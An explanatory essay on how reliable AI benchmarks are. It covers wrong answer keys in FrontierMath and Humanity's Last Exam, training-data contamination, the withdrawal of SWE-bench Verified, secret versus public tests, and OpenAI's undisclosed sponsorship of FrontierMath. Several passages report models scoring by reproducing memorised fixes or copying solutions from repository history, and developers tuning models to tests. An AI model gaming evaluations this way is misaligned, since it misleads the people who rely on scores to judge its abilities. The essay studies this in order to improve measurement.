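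These turned out to be two faults among many. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath contained more errors than expected. Epoch then began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one at a time. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released version 2 on 12 June, with these changes:

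| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The total is 147 of the 350 problems. A third of 350 is only about 117, so the later stages of the review must have added problems to the count, not just removed false alarms.

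Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A small error can be critical because one missing condition or wrong sign may change every digit of a 25-digit answer. Such specific answers are hard to guess, but they also make a nearly correct answer key useless.

The launch estimate was most likely so far off because the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Reading a solution and finding each step plausible is a weaker check than solving the problem from scratch, and few reviewers can have had the days or weeks that the harder problems take. The set was also still growing, but that can't be the main reason. A version from late November 2024 had 180 problems. If only nine of those were faulty, the other 138 faulty problems would have to be among the 170 added later, which would make four out of five of the later problems wrong.

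### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that a share e of the problems have wrong keys. A perfect solver gets every problem right, but the marking program rejects its answers to the faulty ones, so it scores only 1 − e. For a model that would score a on a test without errors, the expected score is

observed score = a × (1 − e)

A perfect solver would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath version 1 and 62% on Tier 4, assuming that faulty problems never earn a point and that faults are equally common among the problems a model can and can't solve.

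The formula can be tested on models that took both versions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it before the audit. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists its scores on version 2 as 82.46% and 58.54%. GPT-5 Pro went from 13% on the old Tier 4 to 19.5% on the new one, according to Epoch AI. Dividing each old score by 1 − e gives the prediction:

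| Model and tiers | Version 1 | Predicted for version 2 | Actual on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 13% | 20% | 20% |

This is a very good fit for such a crude formula. Wrong answer keys are enough to explain the jump on Tier 4, without any improvement in the models. The GPT-5 Pro row is a weaker check than it looks, because Epoch had changed the token budget and re-marked a problem since its first run. On Tiers 1 to 3, the formula overshoots by five points. That could be chance, or the faulty problems may have been somewhat harder than the rest, since mistakes are more likely in longer derivations.

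The close match on Tier 4 is also partly luck. Version 2 has only 41 private Tier 4 problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if Epoch drew another set of similar problems:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.585 and n = 41, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 43% to 74%. Even if the old score of 38% were exact, the new score would be consistent with any error rate between about 14% and 49%. It is not consistent with the launch estimate of 5%, which would have put GPT-5.4 Pro at about 39% after the corrections.

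GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, where the maximum possible under the answer key was 57%. A reader who saw only the 50% would naturally have thought that half the test was still beyond the model.

### A limit of the models or of the key?

The same arithmetic changes how to interpret Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models had between them solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The audit found errors in 128 problems in these tiers. At most ten of those could have been public samples, so 118 to 128 were private, leaving 162 to 172 sound private problems. If a faulty problem could never earn a point, the models had already solved nearly every solvable private problem in 2025, and nearly all of the remaining 125 were faulty. GPT-5's hundred failed attempts at each of ten unsolved problems would then mostly be failures to reproduce a wrong answer.

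The match is probably less exact than it looks. Models may have been able to work around some of the errors by guessing what the writer meant, as they seem to have done with the faulty sample on Artin's conjecture. In that case, models still couldn't solve some of the sound problems. But the plateau that Epoch saw in late 2025 was at least partly due to errors in the answer key, which nobody could have known from the scores alone.

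### Why the order held, and where the scores are now

Epoch AI found that models ranked in much the same order on version 2, though all scored higher. The formula explains this, because wrong answer keys reduce every model's score by the same factor. If two-fifths of the keys are wrong, two models that would score 80% and 60% on a sound test score 48% and 36% instead. Their order stays the same, but the gap narrows from 20 points to 12. Random variation shrinks much less, so it is harder to tell models of similar ability apart.

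The models' ranking is reliable only if faults in the test affect all their scores equally. Epoch's grader fault of January 2026 affected some models' scores more than others. All five entries whose scores rose after regrading were OpenAI models, and each had been missing about two points for a problem that its rivals had actually failed.

When version 2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. henry later gives its Tier 4 score as 90.2%, a difference of one problem. GPT-6 Astra then solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems, or 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98%. These included the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to Pantone's own. Epoch declared the tier saturated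 about fourteen months after it had opened with a top score of around 5%.

A week later, in a run that Epoch AI began on 29 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems. Epoch's data for this autumn also include scores of 95% for Claude Opus 5.5, 90% for GPT-6 Sol and 78% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test still separates weaker models well, with Mistral Large 4 scoring 27% and Grok 4.7 scoring 17%. At the top, a single problem separates Astra from a perfect score. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model would solve every problem of this kind, since a model that solves 93% of them would get all 41 right about one time in twenty.

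The perfect score is also good evidence that the answer key is correct. If GPT-6.1 Sol had not seen the answers, it worked out all 41 itself, and two long numbers hardly ever match by accident. An answer in the key could still be wrong only if the model made the same mistake as the people who wrote or corrected it. A test this hard is therefore easiest to check when it is almost no longer useful for comparing the best models.

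### Errors in a test anyone can download

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful comparison for judging whether the mistakes would have been found sooner if everyone could see the problems. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released its 2,500 specialist questions from many fields in early 2025 for anyone to download.

About six months later FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, examined the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each stored answer and its accompanying reasoning, and human experts checked a sample. FutureHouse concluded that 29% of the answers, give or take four points, directly conflicted with published research.

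One of its examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas at room temperature and probably too reactive to be called noble. A reader who knows some school chemistry can follow this argument and decide whether they agree.

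FutureHouse largely blamed how the organisers had gathered questions. A question qualified only if leading models got it wrong, and reviewers did not have to verify the reasoning in full if this would take more than five minutes. Choosing questions that models get wrong also favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and that models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The models are marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only those 145 get into the exam, so more than a third of its questions are faulty, compared with 5% of those submitted.

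The exam's maintainers commissioned their own expert review and put the error rate for biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. The two estimates cover slightly different questions, and one measures conflicts with published papers while the other measures disagreement between experts. Even by the lower estimate, nearly one answer in five is in doubt.

Physics looks worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-marked the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47% to 79%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47% to 76%. By the formula above, increases of this size correspond to errors in about 40% of the questions, almost the same share as in FrontierMath. The gap between the two models grew from a quarter of a point to three points.

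The experts also examined three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They audited 152 cases and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them and the model for four. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the usual cause was a grader that marked by fixed rules. On UGPhysics, the benchmark itself was at fault in 18 of 22 cases. Average scores rose by 46 points after the experts dropped the flawed questions and corrected the marking.

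So publication does not keep errors out or guarantee that anyone finds them quickly. In FrontierMath's public samples, the faulty formula in the Artin problem went unreported for four months. Another public problem, labelled PLD1, was misstated in a set dated February 2025. Epoch AI found that several models had given the right answer to the question as written, 281,718,171,540, but were marked wrong because the writer had intended a different one. Several models agreeing on the same twelve-digit number is a strong hint that the answer key doesn't fit the question, but the problem was not corrected until January 2026.

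Access to a test seems to help find wrong answers only when someone competent has a reason to look. FutureHouse had the tools, the interest, and no need for permission. With FrontierMath, OpenAI was the outside party that could look closely, and its complaint apparently set off the audit. A developer has much more reason to investigate when its model loses points than when an error in the answer key gains it points.

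Publishing the questions also lets outsiders check the corrections. Anyone can read the oganesson question and decide whether FutureHouse was right. Epoch says it has corrected 135 problems, but only a few people can check whether the new versions are sound.

### Letting models find the suspects

Mathematicians can't re-solve several hundred research problems every year, so auditors look for easily spotted signs that a problem is worth checking.

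The simplest sign of a wrong answer key is that almost every model gets the question wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, gave models four existing statistics exams written for people. It then took every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam materials. This revealed wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on the ACTM, a high-school exam. According to one key, a study supported neither type of statistical inference, but it did support an inference about the population. The other key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions that were checked had correct keys but were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see, so near-universal failure is a reason to check a key but does not prove it wrong.

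Researchers at Stanford University use a subtler sign in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Models that do well on the rest of the test should get a sound item right more often than models that do badly. If the weak models are marked right and the strong ones are marked wrong, the answer key may contain a common mistake that the strong models avoid. The researchers compute such statistics for every item and send the items with the most unusual results to experts. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items had real problems.

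This method needs only a table of which model got which item right, so the owner of a secret test could publish the table and let outsiders run the analysis without revealing the questions. But it can't show whether an item is faulty if every model fails it, because there is then no difference between strong and weak models to measure. When FrontierMath appeared, this was the case for nearly every problem, sound or faulty.

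A capable model can also work through a problem, compare its result with the official solution and point to the step where the two differ. A mathematician then has to judge only that step, which is far less work than solving the problem from scratch. The models of 2024 were too weak to do this for FrontierMath, but by the spring of 2026 they were evidently good enough to help find errors in two-fifths of its problems.

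### When the audit is wrong

An audit can be biased even if each of its corrections is right. If auditors examine only the answers marked wrong, they can find points that were wrongly denied but not points that were wrongly awarded, so scores can only go up. A fair audit also examines a random sample of the answers marked right. This matters little for FrontierMath, with its enormous answers, but it matters a great deal for a multiple-choice test.

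Using models to repair a test for models is also somewhat circular. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 make the same mistake about a theorem, they may both report a correct answer key as wrong. A tired reviewer might accept their answer, and later models that make the same mistake would earn a point for it. Epoch's human review is the main protection against this. Pantone's remark that GPT-6 Astra's solution resembled the writer's own is also reassuring, but it concerns only one problem.

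Audit software can also fail without any sign that something is wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five such failures in audits of benchmark validity. One common check is to change a question's format but not its meaning and see whether the model's score stays the same. A score that depends on where the line breaks fall doesn't measure much of interest. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, only 0.2% of the format changes left the text as it was, judged by an older piece of code. But the program that did the scoring built its own prompt, and none of the changes appeared in it. The same happened on BBQ, a test of social bias. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, 83% of the changes were lost.

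An auditor who trusted this check would have given a model the same question twice, got the same score and concluded that the benchmark was robust. A related tool, which was supposed to rearrange sentences, did nothing in 57% to 93% of cases because it searched for phrases that the questions did not contain. The researchers fixed both faults. They also published a running log of when they found each fault, which results it affected and how the numbers changed, so that readers could check the audit.

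Epoch AI has started to publish Benchmark Reviews, which examine individual tests. Ganhotra, who writes about AI benchmarks, has proposed a stricter rule, that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail. FrontierMath partly meets this rule. For the two faults of January 2026, Epoch recorded what went wrong, which models it re-marked or retested, and which of them gained. For version 2, its changelog gives only the number of problems corrected and removed in each set.

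Epoch could publish much more detail without revealing any problem. For each of the 147, it could state whether the fault was in the question, the answer key or the grader; whether a person or a model found it; whether a model had proposed the new answer; and which models' scores changed. Outsiders still couldn't check the mathematics, but they could see whether the corrections had favoured one company's models and how many of the new answers had come from the kind of system the test is meant to measure.

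## Why test questions are kept secret, and what secrecy achieves

If Epoch published FrontierMath, any mathematician could check it for errors. Epoch doesn't, mainly because publication can't be undone. It can still release the problems later, but once copies are in training data, nobody can remove them from every model. A leak would particularly harm FrontierMath because a model that had memorised a 25-digit answer would get full marks for that problem without doing any mathematics. Outsiders could rarely inspect the model's training data for leaked answers, and replacing several hundred specialist problems would be slow.

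### How published questions reach a model

The simplest way for a test question to enter a model's training data is direct copying, when text gathered from the internet includes the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, lists three less direct sources: a paraphrase of the question, the document the question came from, and later discussion of the benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions and synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote. A forum thread in which two mathematicians compare answers could be enough to leak a FrontierMath problem.

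Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how common this is, but the developers of Olmo 3 do. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose the same task as a test question in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. A program picked out the texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they matched. The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest website. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

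Developers try to filter out such material, usually by searching for long stretches of text that match a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such a function. A model that learned it there has arguably just learned to program. FrontierMath problems have to be new, so they should have far fewer duplicates written independently of the benchmark, at least while they stay private.

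A model can also memorise a question without this changing its answer, as *Excess Separability* notes, so finding a copy in the training data doesn't show how much the score rose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a small model. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 15,000 clean examples and another on a set of about the same size that included three copies of each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% for the clean one. On the 2025 AIME, the contaminated model scored 40% and the clean one 22%.

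A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 60% on the same AIME. Cheating therefore helped a lot, but less than training on more than eighty times as much clean data. A score of 40% also wouldn't look suspicious, since a model that has seen every answer can still get some wrong.

### Practising for a known test

A developer can also raise a model's score without using any of the test's questions, for example by training it on new questions of the same kind. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) classes this as "domain-level" contamination. To test how far such training carries over, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, which the model had not been trained on in any form.

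Olmo 3 didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, because the model gets better at a particular test but not at related ones. The comparison is weak, though, because the model scored only 28% on the puzzles, where guessing would give about 24%. A score that close to chance may not rise even if the model's reasoning has improved somewhat.

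The researchers then reduced the reworded problems to 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally. Scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows that duplicates at that rate could raise MuSR scores, but the search of Olmo's data had found no duplicates of MuSR problems.

Developers can also tune towards a test by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company trains twenty equally good versions, and chance typically moves each one's score on a public test by two points. On average, the highest of the twenty scores will be nearly four points too high. If the company releases the top-scoring version and reports its score, the result is inflated even though the training data contain nothing from the test. Preventing the company from running the test rules out this kind of selection.

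Epoch AI uses the word "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which developers prioritize high scores while their models lag at the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. Secrecy makes this harder, but a developer can still read FrontierMath's twelve public problems, pay mathematicians to write hundreds more in the same style, and train its models on them.

### A school test written twice

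The clearest way to find out how publishing a test affects scores is to write a matching test and keep it secret. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the collection of school word problems that had been public since 2021.

Their writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality check. The team then removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

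The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team checked this in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test may have been slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

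Some newer models did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower in almost every version and size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But this likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation between models, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the whole explanation. Training on similar problems or choosing model versions by their GSM8K scores could also cause such drops.

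The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems without remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination matters most when a test is near the limit of what a model can do, because a model gains nothing from remembering the answer to a problem it can easily solve. FrontierMath was far beyond every model when it appeared, so a leak could have distorted its scores much more than GSM8K's.

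The team promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset is now public, so anyone can compare it with the original. School arithmetic no longer separates the best models, and the dispute over contamination has moved to programming tests.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and has to write a fix, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI released this selection in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It became a standard way to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

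Leaked solutions were one reason. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to fifteen turns, to test how much information about the task they could produce. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini produced the change that had fixed the bug, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification code. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the most serious cases for this.

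The other reason was that the automatic tests rejected correct work. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One task is about improving diagrams of Python code, and its tests fail unless the solution contains a function named "get_annotation".
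- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found difficult, because OpenAI didn't audit the others. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass a faulty task without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which would leave hardly any room for real improvement.

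The leaks and the faulty tests made each other worse. A programmer can't tell from the description alone that a function must be called "get_annotation", but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it.

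Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score. The best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a leak of this size could look like half a year of progress. However, GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well, and OpenAI didn't calculate how much of any model's score came from memory.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, but its evidence also counted against its own model and benchmark. Its examples are public, so readers can compare the text the models reproduced from memory with the original fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

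OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new test's 731 public tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Those records were in the material the models received during the test, so the models didn't have to remember the answers.

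Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorisation to their coding scores but still report the scores. As a remedy, OpenAI proposes having experts write more tests privately. That would deal with the leaks but not the faulty tests, and fewer people would be able to notice the faults.

### Do secret tests last longer?

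*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older tests and tests with fewer questions were more likely to be saturated. Whether a test was public or private made no reliable difference, although secret tests would be expected to stay useful for longer if publication spoils them.

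To measure saturation, the researchers take the gap between the highest score and the fifth-highest and divide it by the gap's standard error. They then calculate

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. For example, the top five scores on MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, run from 98.2% to 99.2%. This 1-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92. The standard error is larger than the usual formula would give because the researchers reduce the weight of a test's size to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results.

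The study classed 56 tests as public and only four as private, based on whether the benchmark and its correct answers were publicly accessible. Four is far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The two classes also leave out much of the variation in what tests publish. FrontierMath, one of the 60, publishes a few of its problems, and other tests publish their questions but not the answers.

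Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't show whether secrecy works, because saturation is different from contamination. The best models' scores can bunch together because the models have all mastered the task, they have all seen the answers, or the test has too few questions to separate them. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, yet its saturation index is 0.99, with top scores of around 79%. Contamination can even make a test look less saturated, because if only one of five companies trains on the answers, its model pulls ahead of the others.

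Keeping test questions secret is meant to prevent models from raising their scores by memorizing answers. A secret test still saturates when models learn to solve its problems. The rapid rise in Tier 4 scores was real progress in mathematics if FrontierMath's problems stayed secret, but some of it may have come from memorization if they leaked, and the index would be the same in either case.

This ambiguity is hard to remove for public tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that a model from at least one of the three companies had scored above 80% on 27 of them. The paper adds that it is generally unknown whether these high scores come mainly from ability or from contamination.

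Comparing a public test with a closely matched secret one, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a much better way to judge what secrecy achieves. The experiments on MuSR and the AIME suggest that secrecy can help more on harder material than it did on school arithmetic.

### What still leaks from a secret test

To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that companies typically don't train on such material, but as a precaution they held back a few finished problems that no model had received. If a later model did much better on the problems already used than on those held back, that would suggest the used problems had leaked.

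Epoch sends the private FrontierMath problems to a company whenever it tests one of that company's hosted models. The company also receives its model's attempts, but not the answer key. Withholding the key used to be good protection, since specialists would have needed days or weeks to solve each problem. It is weaker protection now that the best models can solve nearly all of Tier 4, because a company could use a strong model to write an answer key for training a cheaper one. Epoch can't rule this out from the scores.

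A sponsor may be able to see a benchmark's questions before any test is run. Only the holdout set was fully secret from OpenAI, FrontierMath's sponsor, so the public had less access to the questions than one of the companies whose models the test ranked.

### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Some test makers have a safety reason for secrecy, separate from the concern about inflated scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions presented in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Many of them depend on know-how that scientists normally learn through lab work. The test's makers keep the questions private because a full set of questions and answers could help someone trying to produce a dangerous virus. If the set entered training data, models might also acquire the skill the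 test is meant to detect.

Readers who know nothing about virology can still interpret the score because it comes with a human comparison. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. But readers have to trust the test's makers that the questions are relevant and the answers correct.

This reason for secrecy still applies after the test saturates, because old instructions for handling a virus may be as dangerous as new ones. It doesn't apply to FrontierMath, since publishing its math problems would endanger nobody. The case for keeping FrontierMath secret depends entirely on preventing contamination, so it weakens as the problems become less useful as a test.

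### Compromises between open and closed

In a March 2025 reply to Matolcsi, Glazer himself said he didn't know whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the work of explaining its results in roundabout ways. For future projects, he suggested collecting about thirty new problems a month, testing every model on them immediately and then publishing them.

Matolcsi liked the idea but doubted that anyone could keep finding good problems with numerical answers. Thirty a month is 360 a year, slightly more than the original FrontierMath contained. He suggested using proof problems from existing competitions and having experienced competition graders mark them. MathArena, a project that also takes its questions from mathematics competitions, tests models soon after each competition takes place, so the questions are new to them. Readers can see the questions and compare the models with human contestants.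 However, one year's competition may be easier than the last, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model.

A test maker can also keep one set of questions secret for years and publish it once it has served its purpose. GSM1k had a release date from the beginning. Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval*, a test based on elaborate puzzles from puzzle-hunting competitions, became fully public in July 2026. Epoch could do the same with Tier 4, now that one model has solved every private problem in it. Readers could then see what the earlier scores of 5%, 38% and 98% meant, and outsiders could check the corrected answers. But Epoch would lose a test that still distinguishes between weaker models. Järviniemi guessed in 2025 that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI would prevent such a release.

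Epoch AI has also hidden what kind of task a test contains. Its *Chess Puzzles* gives models 100 new chess positions, each with a single best move. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* does the same with a game that Epoch won't name. A program plays random games, stops partway through and keeps the positions in which one move is better than all the others. The model receives the position as text and submits a move, which a program compares with the answer key. Epoch withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' attempts because any of them could reveal the game.

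Keeping the game itself secret makes it hard to practise for the test, whereas keeping only the questions secret does not. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at the mystery game, although it seems unlikely that their developers trained them on it. If so, at least some of the progress on benchmarks comes from reasoning that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The companies could still identify the game from the text that Epoch sends to their models, so the secrecy depends partly on them not looking. Other readers can see from a rising score that models are getting better at something, but they can't try a position or tell whether the game is closer to noughts and crosses or to chess.

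| Arrangement | What outsiders see | When they see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample with a private set (FrontierMath) | A few questions and answers | From the start | The sample may not resemble the rest |
| Holdout set (FrontierMath, GSM1k's spare problems) | A separate score on the held-back questions, if the tester reports it | After each test | Few questions, so the comparison is imprecise |
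| Fresh questions, published after use (Glazer's proposal, MathArena) | All the questions | Soon after the models have taken the test | Needs a constant supply, and difficulty may change |
| Fixed set, published on retirement (GSM1k, EnigmaEval) | All the questions | After months or years | Errors may stay hidden while the scores still matter |
| Undisclosed game (Mystery Game Puzzles) | How Epoch makes and marks the puzzles | From the start, with no date for naming the game | Readers can't judge the difficulty |

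## Who owns the test, who runs it and under what conditions

Who wrote a test or paid for it hardly matters if readers can check the test themselves. When a developer reports a high score on a secret test, its model may be good at the subject, but the developer may also have trained the model on the problems, run it under unusually generous conditions or reported only the best of many runs. Outsiders can investigate some of these possibilities when a test is public, but when it is secret they mostly have to guess from what they know about the people who hold the problems. A company's own score on problems it owns is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a tester with nothing to gain. This is true even if the company is honest, because readers can't tell whether it is.

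FrontierMath's first readers didn't learn that OpenAI had supported the benchmark until 20 December 2024, six weeks after the launch. They learned in January 2025 that OpenAI also owned the problems.

### What OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

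The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. A new version of the technical paper went online about seven hours before the announcement. It included a line thanking OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

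Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who the sponsor was either. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided email and online editors to keep the problems from leaking, while an AI company was receiving them under contract. The contract only partly excuses this because, as Epoch AI acknowledged, Epoch had been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. It told some of them, without naming the company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and wrote that openness towards the contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal. Some critics thought that contributors who worried about the pace of AI might have refused to take part if they had known.

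### Promises that nobody could check

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the material. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. In the discussion of the forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one participant asked whether OpenAI might have used the FrontierMath problems to validate a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of another model's reasoning. If the grader gives high marks to reasoning that ends in correct answers, the developer knows that it works and can use it to train the main model on different problems.

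Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not trained on FrontierMath data, or on data inspired by it, and had not used the benchmark to guide the development of o1 or o3. His statement went further than the verbal agreement, but outsiders couldn't verify it without seeing OpenAI's training data and experiment records.

Several people urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. One contributing mathematician replied that this wouldn't be very reassuring, since nobody could check whether OpenAI kept to it, and developers often train on test data without noticing. Another participant still saw some value in a written promise, because a company that broke it would face a greater legal risk if an employee reported it.

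Glazer personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. The economist Paul Romer disagreed about the incentive. He argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a scientist caught lying loses a career, but a technology company in a winner-take-all market may need a lie to work only until it has an unbeatable lead. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

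That prediction was wrong. Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had reported. This is good evidence that Epoch could publish results its sponsor would dislike. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI's score was accurate, because Epoch tested a different version of the model.

### Why the scores differed

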